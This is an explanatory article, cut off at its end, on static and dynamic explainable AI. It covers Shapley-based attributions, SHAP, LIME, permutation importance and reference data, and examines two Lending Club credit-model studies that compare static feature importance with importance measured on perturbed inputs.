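# Static and dynamic explainable AI: explaining a fixed model on fixed data, and explaining it when the data change

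## What a feature attribution says about a model

Machine-learning models learn from past examples to predict an outcome. Many of the most accurate ones combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow by reading the model. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops methods for describing what such models do. One common description is a feature attribution, which assigns each input (or "feature") a number for how much it contributed to the model's output for one case.

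A lender's model might estimate the risk of default using three features: a loan's interest rate, the borrower's annual income and the payments received so far. These features come from Kridel, Dineen and colleagues (2024), who fitted several kinds of model to loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending company, in *Model Interpretation and Explainability*. Lenders have a practical need for attributions because, as Kridel and colleagues point out, a bank in the United States must give reasons when it refuses an applicant, and banks typically derive those reasons from the scoring model.

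### Training, held-out and deployment data

The lender starts with records of old loans whose outcomes it knows. It fits the model to some of these loans, the training data, and checks the model's accuracy on others that it left out of the fitting, the held-out data. Deployment data are the loans the model scores once it is in use, and the lender may not learn their outcomes for years.

A good score on held-out data is weaker evidence than it looks, because the held-out loans usually come from the same pool as the training loans and share its accidental patterns. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of the held-out posts right. Attributions for single posts showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred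 in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, a pattern that posts from elsewhere would lack.

### One case or the whole dataset

An attribution is local, meaning it concerns one borrower, while feature importance is global and gives one number per feature for a whole dataset. An analyst can compute a feature's importance by averaging the absolute values of its attributions over many borrowers, or measure it directly as the accuracy the model loses when the feature becomes useless.

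Local and global results can differ. Payments may hardly matter across all the loans and still determine the score of a borrower who has paid almost nothing. A refused applicant needs the local result, while the global one is more useful to a regulator reviewing the model as a whole.

### The Shapley value

Many attribution methods borrow a rule from cooperative game theory. Shapley asked in 1953 how a group of players should divide what they earn together, when each player's usefulness depends on who else is taking part. In the borrowed version the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Write v(S) for the payoff when only the features in the set S take part, and M for the number of features. The share of feature j is then

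φ_j = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j.

The formula adds the features one at a time and averages the change in the payoff when feature j is added, over all possible orders. Three features, here income, payments and the interest rate, can be added in six orders. The interest rate comes first in two of them and last in two, so the change in each of these cases has a weight of 1/3. It comes second in the other two, once after income and once after payments, and each of those changes has a weight of 1/6.

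Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, set out the four properties that make the rule attractive:

- **Efficiency:** the shares, together with a fixed starting amount, add up to the full payoff.
- **Symmetry:** two players who contribute equally to every group receive equal shares.
- **Dummy player:** a player who never changes the payoff receives zero.
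- **Linearity:** the shares in two combined games are the sums of the shares in each.

No other rule has all four properties. But the proof is about dividing a payoff that is already defined, and for a predictive model someone still has to choose the payoff function v.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

The lender's model needs all three inputs, so to compute v for "interest rate and payments only", a method has to put something in the place of income. Many explanation methods use some form of *feature removal*, and *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) fits 26 of them into a single framework based on it. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) found that all the Shapley-value methods they examined draw replacement values from some distribution, run the model on each and average the results; the methods differ in which distribution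 they use.

The conditional (or observational) version, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], draws incomes only from borrowers who resemble this one in interest rate and payments. The interventional version draws them from the whole sample.

A toy example from Merrick and Taly shows the difference for a single model and applicant. A removals firm scores job applicants on two yes-or-no features, "male" and "good lifter", and the model returns 1 for every man and 0 for every woman. In the data, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not. The average output is 0.9. A man who lifts well scores 1, which is 0.1 above the average, and this 0.1 is divided between the features. The interventional version assigns all of it to "male". The conditional version assigns 0.05 to each feature, even though the model ignores lifting, because every good lifter in these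 data is a man. If the replacement values instead come from a uniform distribution, in which women are as common as men, the average output falls to 0.5 and "male" receives 0.5 for the same model and applicant.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that neither version is right in general. They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and then set up to ten features to their averages, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted log-odds of default (the scale on which logistic regression is linear) fell much faster under the interventional ranking. This was nearly guaranteed, because for a linear model the interventional attribution is exactly the change that such a replacement produces. But an applicant who wants a loan from this model cares about that change.

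Their second experiment favored the conditional version. They took real gene-expression data on 1,000 genes, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional version recovered more of the 40 genes because it assigned some of the credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. This is useful to a biologist looking for causes, but it is a fault for a lender that has to explain its own model.

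### SHAP, LIME and permutation importance

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the best-known application of the Shapley value to models. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines v as the conditional expectation above, but most of its practical methods assume that the features are independent, so in effect they compute the interventional version. Its general-purpose method, Kernel SHAP, starts with a number of feature sets S. For each set, it keeps the borrower's own values for the features in S, fills in the others from a sample of past loans, and averages the model's outputs. It then fits a weighted linear regression that predicts these averages from which features are in S. With the right weights, the regression coefficients are the Shapley values.

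The regression saves computing time. Three features have 8 subsets, but the number doubles with each added feature, and Aas and colleagues consider the exact calculation intractable beyond about ten features. They also warn that when features are correlated, Kernel SHAP can be badly wrong by the conditional standard. TreeSHAP, a fast variant for models made of decision trees, accounts for some of the correlation, but it could also be highly inaccurate in their simulations.

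LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of the case and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model with only a few features to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation. They describe the large model near this borrower but may not describe it elsewhere. Unlike SHAP, LIME does not use game theory. The two methods also use different baselines. Aas and colleagues note that Shapley values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for everyone, whereas LIME's values add up to the difference from the average for similar people. A borrower who resembles only high-risk borrowers can therefore get large SHAP values and small LIME values from the same model.

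Permutation importance is a global measure. In *Random Forests*, Breiman shuffled one feature's values among the cases each tree had not been trained on, ran those cases through the tree again, and recorded how much the error of the whole forest rose. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) express the same idea for any fixed model as the ratio of the expected loss with the feature scrambled to the expected loss with it intact. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature.

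Correlation between features causes problems here too. In Breiman's diabetes data, variable 8 ranked second in importance, after variable 2. A forest that used variable 2 alone had an error of 29.7%, and adding variable 8 lowered it only to 29.4%, because the two variables carry much of the same information. Variable 6 ranked third, but adding it instead of variable 8 lowered the error to 26.4%. Shuffling can also create cases that would never occur, such as a borrower with a tiny income and enormous payments. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) considers the unrestricted procedure flawed for that reason.

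### Reference data

The sample that supplies the replacement values is the reference data, also known as background data. Analysts often use the training set, or a part of it, without much thought. For a linear model one can see exactly what the sample does. If f(x) = b + w_1 x_1 + … + w_M x_M and the features are independent, Aas and colleagues show that

φ_0 = b + Σ w_j E[x_j]  and  φ_j = w_j (x_j − E[x_j]).

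The base value φ_0 is the average prediction over the reference data. Each attribution is the feature's weight times the difference between the borrower's value and the reference mean. In the interventional version, this formula holds even when features are correlated.

Suppose the lender's model estimates the risk of default, in percentage points, as 4 + 1.5 × interest rate (in per cent) − 0.1 × income (in thousands of dollars) − 0.5 × payments (in thousands). The reference loans average a rate of 12%, an income of $70,000 and payments of $8,000, so the base value is 11. A borrower with a rate of 18%, an income of $50,000 and payments of $4,000 gets a prediction of 24. The interest rate accounts for 1.5 × 6 = 9 of the 13 extra points, and income and payments for 2 each. The 9 points measure the effect of this borrower's rate relative to the 12% average, which comes from the reference sample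 and not from the model.

Merrick and Taly make this comparison explicit in a real loan model with five features. One high-income applicant had a predicted default risk of 0.28, too high for acceptance. Measured against all applications, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. Measured against accepted applications only, their attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution both times, at 0.10 and 0.11. The differences are modest and come from a single applicant, but an applicant who saw only the first set of attributions would conclude that credit score had nothing to do with the refusal.

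The size of the reference sample also matters. For one prediction in a bike-rental model, Merrick and Taly drew 100 reference cases at random and got an attribution of −10 for the hour of day, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. Using the full test set narrowed the interval to between 0.0 and 5.1. This small average was still misleading because positive and negative values had cancelled out. The hour had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60% of the comparisons with single reference cases.

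Global importance depends on the data slightly differently, through the spread of each feature. In a linear model, the average absolute attribution of a feature is the size of its weight times the feature's average distance from the mean. For a linear model fitted by least squares, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) derives an expected permutation importance of 2 × w_j² × Σ(x_j − mean)², summed over the training cases. If the lender had charged everyone 12%, the interest rate would have had no importance by either measure, whatever its weight.

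### When the data change

X denotes the features and Y the outcome. P(X) describes how common each combination of rate, income and payments is among the loans, and P(Y|X) describes how often loans with a given combination default. Their product is the joint distribution, P(X,Y).

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, market rates might rise so that the average loan carries 17% interest instead of 12%, while borrowers with any given rate, income and payments default as often as before. The borrower from the last example still has a predicted risk of 24. But if the lender uses the new loans as its reference data, the interest rate's attribution drops from 9 to 1.5, making it the smallest of the three contributions instead of the largest.

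Concept drift is a broader term than covariate shift. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba, 2026) defines it as any change over time in P(X,Y), abrupt or gradual, which includes covariate shift. Other writers use the term only for changes in P(Y|X). A recession would change only P(Y|X) if the same kinds of people took out the same kinds of loans but twice as many of them defaulted. If the lender kept its model, the SHAP values would stay the same because their calculation doesn't use the outcomes, but the predictions would be far too low. Permutation importance might well change, since it measures errors against what borrowers actually did. If the lender retrained the model, the weights would change, and so would the attributions for a borrower whose own circumstances had not changed.

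Lenders usually compute an explanation with the model and data fixed, which the literature calls a static setting. They then rely on it in a dynamic setting, where either may change. How long does an attribution remain true, and for which data?

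## Static and dynamic settings: what is held fixed

How long an attribution stays accurate depends on what changes after it is computed. Researchers use "static" and "dynamic" differently, so a reader can't tell from the terms alone what has changed. Some call a setting dynamic when an analyst alters the inputs of a trained model, while others reserve the term for settings where the model itself changes as new data arrive.

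### Altered inputs and a fixed model

The comparison of static with dynamic importance goes back to the loan study by Kridel and colleagues, in the proceedings of a 2020 conference. Their static case was feature importance on the training set. For the dynamic case, they asked whether the same features would matter when a lender used the model for prediction. They had no new applications, so they altered a hold-out sample of existing loans. They multiplied one continuous feature at a time by factors between 0.5 and 1.5, held the other features fixed, and recorded how the predictions changed.

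The formal definitions come from a sequel by the same four researchers, *Unified Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Dineen, Kridel and colleagues, 2024). In a static scenario, the analyst has fixed training and test sets and finds each feature's importance with SHAP, LIME, the model's own weights or a similar measure. In a dynamic scenario, the analyst artificially alters rows of the test set and measures how sensitive the trained model is to the alteration. The notation is f(θ, X′), where θ stands for the parameters the model learned in training and X′ for the altered test set. For a continuous feature j,

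X′_j = p × X_j,

so p = 1 leaves the data unchanged. With p = 1.2, every borrower in the test set gets an interest rate one-fifth higher and keeps the same income and payments. For a yes-or-no feature, p controls how many rows the analyst switches on or off. Dineen and colleagues want altered rows that probably lie outside the data the model learned from.

They describe the procedure as loosely analogous to an evasion attack, in which someone alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. For example, a spammer might misspell a word to get past a filter. The attack comes after training, so it leaves the filter's architecture and learned parameters unchanged, just as the parameters θ stay the same for every value of p. The analogy does not go much further, because an attacker looks for a change that produces a particular error, whereas the analyst multiplies a whole column by a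 preset factor, whatever this does to the predictions.

The two papers define the static setting slightly differently. Kridel and colleagues limited it to the training set, while the later paper also includes the test set. The later definition is better because an unaltered hold-out sample comes from the same population as the training data. Only multiplication by p moves the data away from that population.

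In their conclusion, Dineen and colleagues connect the dynamic case to models in production, where the distributions of features may drift quickly, but their definition does not include that kind of drift. Multiplying the interest-rate column by 1.2 raises every rate by the same proportion and leaves incomes unchanged. When market rates rise, some people stop applying, others borrow less, and the incomes of the remaining applicants may be different too.

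### Data streams and a changing model

In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, Stefanowski (2026) calls a setting "static" when a developer trains a model once and explains it on fixed data. In evolving data streams, by contrast, both the data distribution and the model change over time, so an explanation computed once may become outdated or misleading.

Researchers who work on streams already used the terms this way. *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* (2022) describes a "static model setting", in which training is complete before the explanation starts and there is no incremental learning. *iSAGE* (2023) describes XAI as mainly concerned with single models learned in one batch, and gives online credit-risk scoring as an application where this is no longer enough.

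*iPDP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) writes the model at time t as f_t. When the next observation (x_t, y_t) arrives, the model learns from it and becomes f_{t+1}. A static environment has one model f for all times, while a stream has a sequence of models, each of which may need its own explanation.

Covariate shift is sometimes called "virtual drift", and a change in P(Y|X) "real drift". Virtual drift should in theory leave the model's decision boundary unchanged, whereas real drift requires the model to learn a new one.

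They illustrate this with a synthetic stream and a partial dependence plot, a curve that shows the model's average output at each value of one feature. At first, salary is unrelated to the class the model must predict. A real drift then makes it relevant, and the salary curve changes shape as the model adapts. Next, a virtual drift moves salaries into a new range. The old curve now covers the wrong values, even if the rule the model learned still holds.

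The what-if analysis of Dineen and colleagues is dynamic by their own definition, but by the standard of *iPFI* it takes place in a static model setting because nobody updates the model. A lender that retrains its model every week on new loans and never alters an input by hand is a clear dynamic case for Stefanowski, but falls outside the definition of Dineen and colleagues. A result about one of these cases therefore does not automatically apply to the other. For example, feature importance that stays stable when an analyst scales the interest rate may still change at the next retraining.

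### What can vary

A definition that covers both usages has to list what may change. A setting is static if the model, the data on which someone explains it and the reference data are all fixed. It is dynamic if at least one of them changes after the explanation, or if someone varies it on purpose. Three dynamic settings matter most:

- In the **what-if setting**, an analyst runs a fixed model on artificially altered inputs.
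- In the **shifted-data setting**, a fixed model meets real data that differ from its training data.
- In the **updated-model setting**, the developer retrains or adjusts the model as data arrive.

The table applies these terms to the lender. Its third column concerns the interventional SHAP values of one borrower whose own circumstances stay the same.

| What varies | Example | This borrower's SHAP values | Setting |
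|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The lender explains old loans with the old model and the old reference sample | Same | Static |
| Inputs | An analyst raises every held-out borrower's interest rate by 20% | Same for the real borrower; the altered copy gets its own | What-if |
| Input distribution, P(X) | Market rates rise, so new loans carry higher rates | Same, if the lender keeps the old reference sample | Shifted-data |
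| Input–outcome relation, P(Y\|X) | In a recession, similar borrowers default twice as often | Same | Shifted-data |
| Reference data | The lender replaces a sample of old loans with recent ones | Usually different | Shifted-data if the population has changed; otherwise dynamic, but none of the three |
| Model | The lender retrains on recent loans | Usually different | Updated-model |

As the rows for P(X) and P(Y|X) show, one borrower's attributions stay correct when either distribution changes. But a change in P(X) can reorder the features by importance, even if every individual attribution stays correct.

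Several rows of the table often apply at once. A rise in market rates changes P(X). It may also change how often borrowers with given features default, which would give the lender reason to retrain. Retraining normally involves a new training set, from which many analysts draw their reference data. By then nearly everything in the table has changed, so the difference between the old and new explanations has no single cause.

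### One model, one case, two attributions

The row for reference data is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a model computes f = 2a + b, and we want to explain its prediction of 9 for a = 3, b = 3. Each feature's attribution is again its weight times the difference between its value and its reference mean.

With reference means of 1 for a and 0 for b, the base value is 2 and the attributions are

- a: 2 × (3 − 1) = 4
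- b: 1 × (3 − 0) = 3

which add up to the 7 points between the base value and the prediction. Now let the reference mean of a be 3 instead of 1. The base value rises to 6, and the attributions become

- a: 2 × (3 − 3) = 0
- b: 1 × (3 − 0) = 3

The model, the case and the prediction are the same, but *a* has gone from making the larger contribution to making none. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a person's height and weight receive zero because both are average.

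The zero means that a does not distinguish this case from the reference cases. The model still uses a, since raising a by 1 raises the output by 2 under either reference. The zero is therefore the wrong number for someone who wants to know what to change to get a different prediction.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make the same point with features that interact. Their model is f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. With (0, 0) as the single reference point, each feature receives ½, because changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0. With (1, 0) as the reference, the first feature receives 0 and the second receives 1, because only the second differs from the reference. They regard both results as valid answers to different comparison questions.

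*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021), by contrast, treats it as a disadvantage of SHAP that every value is a comparison with background data, when the user wanted to know the effect of truly leaving a feature out. In its example of a linear model, the SHAP values match what one would expect from the formula when the reference is all zeros, but are drastically different when the background is 100 points drawn uniformly between 0 and 10. In the case above, a zero reference would give 6 for a and 3 for b, the two terms of the sum.

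But the zero reference is also a comparison. No borrower has a credit score of 0, and for many features the zero point is a convention. If someone measured a from a different starting point, so that the same case read 2 instead of 3, and rewrote the model to give the same predictions, the attribution against zero would fall from 6 to 4, while the attribution against the mean would stay the same. The TrustyAI paper acknowledges that choosing zeros relies on knowing the inner workings of the model, which users of an explanation usually don't. Sarpong and Commey are right that an attribution needs a stated reference, and a lender can at most choose one that fits the question.

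### Drawing the reference sample again

Changing the reference distribution changes the quantity that SHAP estimates, while drawing a different sample from the same distribution changes only the estimate. Even so, a new sample can make the explanation look just as different to the person who receives it. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whom a credit model refuses a loan with high confidence. One run of SHAP ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration at the top. A second run, with the same model and the same application, replaces all three with savings, checking account and credit history.

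Their experiments used 100 background rows per run, a size common in the official SHAP tutorials. Redrawing those rows was the intended source of variation. Kernel SHAP also chooses at random which feature sets to evaluate, and they could not fully control this, so they do not attribute all of the disagreement to the background sample. In the definition of a static setting, "the same reference data" should therefore mean the same rows, or so many rows that a redraw hardly matters.

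Hwang and colleagues also tested the common shortcut of summarizing the reference data with K-means, which groups similar rows and keeps one weighted center per group. The shortcut made repeated runs agree better, but the summary has a different distribution from the full training set, and the explanations could be far from those computed with the full set. Dineen and colleagues used this shortcut for their SHAP values, so they measured static importance relative to a K-means summary of the training data.

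### Cases near the border

A new applicant from the old population is a static case. The applicant needs their own attribution, but the existing attributions are unaffected. "Fixed data" therefore has to mean a fixed population, not a fixed list of rows. Otherwise, every model would be in a dynamic setting as soon as it scored its first new applicant. However, the lender cannot tell from one applicant whether the population has changed. Someone with an interest rate of 25% may be an unusual borrower from the old population or one of the first from a new one, and the lender will need many more applications to find out.

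When the model is fixed but the reference data are refreshed, the classification depends on the reason for the refresh. If the lender replaces the reference sample because its applicants have changed, the case belongs to the shifted-data setting, and the attributions now compare each borrower with current applicants. If the lender only wants a different comparison, such as with accepted applicants instead of all applicants, the population is the same. The setting is still dynamic by the definition above, but the new attributions are not evidence of drift. A lender that monitors its attributions for drift should keep the reference sample fixed, because otherwise each refresh can look like a change in the borrowers.

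A lender that retrains its model every January is in the updated-model setting when it compares December's explanations with February's. The model is fixed from February to December, so any drift during those months belongs to the shifted-data setting. The stream learners that Muschalik and colleagues describe update with every observation, so they never have a fixed period like this.

Retraining can change explanations even if the population has not changed. Hwang and colleagues trained models repeatedly on the same data with different random seeds and compared the SHAP values. Changing the seed generally caused more disagreement than redrawing the reference rows on their two small datasets, which had 392 and 988 rows, and generally caused less on the two with about 45,000. A small lender therefore has more reason than a large one to expect its explanations to change after routine retraining,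 and less reason to treat the change as evidence that its borrowers have changed.

If the reference data change on the same day as the model, the two effects can hide each other. In the earlier example, the reference means were 1 and 0. If retraining changes the model to f = 3a + b while the reference mean of a rises from 1 to 2, the attribution of a for the case (3, 3) falls from 4 to 3 × (3 − 2) = 3, even though the model's coefficient on a has increased. Running the new model against the old reference data separates the two changes. The attribution is then 3 × (3 − 1) = 6, so the new model raised it by 2 and the new reference data then lowered it by 3.

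**Retraining inside an explanation method.** *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) covers methods that compute Shapley values by retraining the model on every subset of the features. The setting is still static, because the data stay the same and the lender does not use the extra models to score anyone.

### "Static" as "no follow-up questions"

In research on how people use explanations, "static" has a third meaning. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), which introduced IBM's AI Explainability 360 toolkit, calls an explanation static if it does not change in response to feedback from the person receiving it. An interactive explanation lets that person ask for more detail or for another kind of explanation, for example in a dialogue. This distinction is about how the user interacts with the explanation, not whether the data or the model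 change.

Arya and colleagues classify SHAP, LIME and sensitivity analysis as static. The perturbation test in the loan study is a sensitivity analysis, so they would class as static the procedure that Kridel and colleagues introduced as the dynamic case.

Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, tested whether conversation improves on static explanations in this sense. They showed 120 people explanations of image classifiers and asked them to pick the most accurate of three networks. The networks made identical predictions on the images shown, so participants could compare them only by their explanations. Half of the participants then asked a human expert questions by text, believing they were talking to an AI system. The other half read about the explanations for 15 minutes. Conversation significantly improved comprehension, trust and the choice of network. Reading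 did not, and it lowered participants' acceptance of the explanations.

The classifiers and their explanations stayed the same during the experiment, so nothing varied in the table's terms. The gains came from what people learned about a fixed explanation. The same is true of *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which replaced the human expert with a model that answers questions about images and text, and tested it on 60 people. Neither experiment tests whether an attribution still holds when the data change.

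An explanation can be both interactive and part of a dynamic setting. Some tools offer what-if analysis, in which users edit an input and watch the output change. Others accept corrections to an explanation and retrain the model on them. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites the CAIPI system as an example of learning from user corrections, which puts CAIPI in the updated-model setting. By contrast, a chart that recalculates feature importance after every new loan but doesn't let users ask questions is static in Arya and colleagues' sense and dynamic in Stefanowski's.

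## The two studies that compared static and dynamic importance

The same four researchers compared static with dynamic importance in two papers and reached nearly opposite conclusions. The papers were published three years apart, although both circulate as preprints from 2024. The proceedings list the loan study as Dolk, Kridel and colleagues (2020), *Model Interpretation and Explainability towards Creating Transparency in Prediction Models*, for a conference held in Hawaii from 7 to 10 January 2020. Dineen and colleagues published the follow-up at the same annual conference in January 2023 and posted the preprint in May 2024.

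### The loan study: models and static rankings

Kridel and colleagues drew 20,000 loans from Lending Club's public records, half of them good and half bad. They counted a loan as bad if the borrower had defaulted or was behind on payments, and as good if the borrower had repaid it in full or had no negative marks so far. Some of the good loans were therefore still running and could go bad later. Because of the even split, it is normal for a model to predict that about 50% of these loans are bad, although a real lender would not have such a high share of bad loans.

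They compared four models:

| Model | How it works | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | Adds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors so far | 94.1% |
| Random forest | Combines many separately grown decision trees | 90.0% |
| Logistic regression | Adds up weighted features and converts the sum to a probability | 88.4% |
| Neural network | Four hidden layers | 87.7% |

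They dropped a simpler neural network that reached 83.1%. They made little effort to tune the models because they cared about the explanations, not the accuracy.

For the static case, they ranked the features with several tools. For the random forest, they used the importance measure for tree models built into the programming library scikit-learn. For all four models, they ranked the features by SHAP values. They also described LIME but left out its global version, partly for lack of space.

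Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) introduced the remaining tool, GAM, in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*. It groups cases with similar attributions, gives one ranking per group, and reports the proportion of cases that each ranking describes best. Kridel and colleagues ran it on 1,000 attributions per class from the neural network and forced the groups to match the two classes, good loans and bad loans.

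Logistic regression's weights can be inspected directly, so they provided a check on SHAP. Nine of the ten most important features by weight were also in SHAP's top ten. The exception was the initial payment, which ranked tenth by weight and eighteenth by SHAP.

The SHAP rankings of the four models overlapped considerably. Total payments received so far was in the top ten for all of them, and the interest rate ranked high in every model except the neural network. In the GAM results, the amount of the last payment ranked first for both good and bad loans. A lender could not use the two payment features to screen new applicants, because payments only exist once a loan is running.

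### The loan study: altered loans

The what-if test covered three features. The interest rate mostly had high importance, annual income had low importance, and the importance of total payments differed between tools. If static importance still held when the data changed, altering the most important features would change the predictions most. The table gives the results of multiplying the interest rate or total payments by factors from 0.8 to 1.2.

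| Altered feature | Model | × 0.8 | × 0.9 | Unaltered | × 1.1 | × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | Logistic regression | 0 | 0.0015 | 0.5865 | 0.948 | 0.988 |
| | Random forest | 0.2525 | 0.339 | 0.538 | 0.554 | 0.548 |
| | Gradient boosting | 0.3015 | 0.208 | 0.532 | 0.4325 | 0.3525 |
| | Neural network | 0.589 | 0.5875 | 0.5865 | 0.5855 | 0.5845 |
| Total payments | Logistic regression | 0.619 | 0.6035 | 0.5865 | 0.5725 | 0.55 |
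| | Random forest | 0.5735 | 0.553 | 0.538 | 0.5085 | 0.466 |
| | Gradient boosting | 0.5305 | 0.5295 | 0.532 | 0.516 | 0.4855 |
| | Neural network | 0.607 | 0.5885 | 0.5865 | 0.5485 | 0.442 |

Kridel and colleagues label these numbers "predicted probability" without saying of what. The numbers are probably shares of loans assigned to a class, rather than average probabilities. Every entry is a multiple of 0.0005, as it would be if loans were counted in a sample of 2,000. A logistic regression also never returns a probability of exactly 0, but it can easily put none of the 2,000 loans in one class. If the entries are shares of loans, they change only when the predicted class of some loans changes, so a model could change its estimate for every borrower without changing the entries.

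In the logistic regression, cutting all interest rates by a fifth put every loan in one class, and raising them by a fifth put 98.8% in the other. Kridel and colleagues expected the interest rate to matter most in this model, and it did, but they considered the model too sensitive to deploy without more work. Over the same range, the share of loans that the neural network put in one class moved from 0.589 to 0.5845, a difference of nine loans in 2,000. This is consistent with the static result, since the interest rate also ranked low in that model's SHAP values.

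The neural network matched its SHAP ranking best. Its predictions responded most to total payments, then to the last payment, then to the monthly installment, the same order as in SHAP. GAM did less well because total payments did not appear among its top features for good loans.

In the random forest, SHAP ranked total payments first, the last payment second and the interest rate third. But the predictions responded most to the interest rate, then to total payments, and hardly at all to the last payment. In the gradient boosting model, the interest rate came first by both measures, but Kridel and colleagues found the predictions "quite insensitive" to total payments, which SHAP ranked second, and more responsive to the last payment, which SHAP ranked third.

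Raising or lowering income by up to 20% never changed any model's share by more than 0.0055, which is consistent with income's low importance.

Kridel and colleagues were also troubled by what they called sign reversals, where the predictions change direction as a feature keeps rising. They reported that the random forest's prediction dropped both when interest rates fell and when they rose. A bank could hardly explain this to a customer or a regulator, and the researchers thought it would probably prevent the model's use in highly regulated industries.

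Their numbers support the general point better than the particular example. Between 0.8 and 1.2, the random forest's share rises to 0.554 as rates increase, then slips to 0.548, but never falls below its starting value. The fall they describe would have to come at larger increases, since their charts extend to 1.5. Gradient boosting shows the pattern clearly, because every altered rate gives a lower share than the unaltered one, yet they describe its reversals as smaller than the random forest's.

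They also say that gradient boosting reacts to higher total payments with a large change of the wrong sign. But in the table, the share falls for all four models when payments rise, including the logistic regression that they use as their standard for sensible behavior.

### The loan study: loan grades

A yes-or-no feature cannot be scaled up by 20%, so for loan grades and loan titles, Kridel and colleagues changed the number of loans in a category. To test grade A, they randomly picked loans with other grades, changed their grade to A, and ran the models again. They increased the number of grade A loans in steps of 5% until it had doubled, and averaged the results of 25 random repetitions at each step.

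Doubling the number of grade A loans raised the logistic regression's share from 0.5785 to 0.674. The random forest's rose from 0.545 to 0.564, gradient boosting's rose from 0.522 to 0.524, and the neural network's stayed at 0.5765. Doubling the number of grade D loans lowered the logistic regression's share to 0.454 and the random forest's to 0.529, and changed the other two by less than 0.001. Doubling the number of loans titled "credit card", a feature with low importance, made almost no difference in any model.

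Kridel and colleagues were surprised by the random forest's weak response because grades A and D had noticeable SHAP scores. But this test was milder than the one for continuous features. Scaling the interest rate changes every loan in the sample, while doubling grade A changes only as many loans as already had that grade. The two tests may also have used different samples or fitted models, since the logistic regression's share for unchanged loans is 0.5865 in one and 0.5785 in the other.

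The grade results also cast some doubt on the logistic regression. Raising interest rates and adding grade A loans both increased its share. Grade A is Lending Club's safest grade, so one of these effects is the opposite of what one would expect, whichever class the share refers to. This is possibly because Lending Club sets interest rates largely by grade. A regression that has both features can give the interest rate a huge weight and let the grades cancel most of it. Its predictions would be reasonable on real loans, where the rate and grade move together. Raising the rate without changing the grade would leave the huge weight uncancelled, which would explain the swing from 0 to 0.988.

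Kridel and colleagues conclude that they have found a previously unidentified "discontinuity" between static and dynamic explanations. They describe the results for the continuous features more mildly, calling the sensitivities "broadly consistent with expectations" with some inconsistencies in the models other than logistic regression. They did not calculate a measure of agreement, so the conclusion depends on how much weight one gives to the two mismatched rankings, the sign reversals, and the weak response to loan grades.

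### The follow-up: from predictions to a score

In the follow-up, Dineen and colleagues set out to replace this reading of charts with a number. The loan study had measured how the model's predictions changed, but they measured how much accuracy it lost. A lender can measure changes in predictions on any set of applications, but measuring lost accuracy requires knowing which loans defaulted.

The algorithm works as follows for a continuous feature j:

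1. Train the model on 80% of the data.
2. Multiply feature j by a factor p in the test set, and run the model.
3. Compare the predictions with the true outcomes using a performance metric such as accuracy. Call the score m_j(p).
4. Repeat this for several values of p between 0 and 2, and take a weighted average of the scores.
5. Subtract the average from the score on the unaltered test set, take the absolute value, and divide by the sum of these differences over all features.

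The weights in the fourth step are

w(p) = 1 − |1 − p|,

so the unaltered data (p = 1) get a weight of 1, and the weight falls to almost 0 as p approaches 0 or 2. (A sentence in the paper puts the unaltered case at p = 0, but this must be a slip, since the formula and the worked example both put it at 1.) The weighted average is

W_j = Σ w(p) m_j(p) / Σ w(p),

and with m(1) for the score on the unaltered test set, the importance of feature j is

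I_j = |m(1) − W_j| / Σ_k |m(1) − W_k|.

Dineen and colleagues illustrate the average for a single feature with five values of p:

| p | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.0050 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.4150 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.9600 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.3500 |
| 1.99 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.0036 |
| Sum | 2.02 | | 1.7336 |

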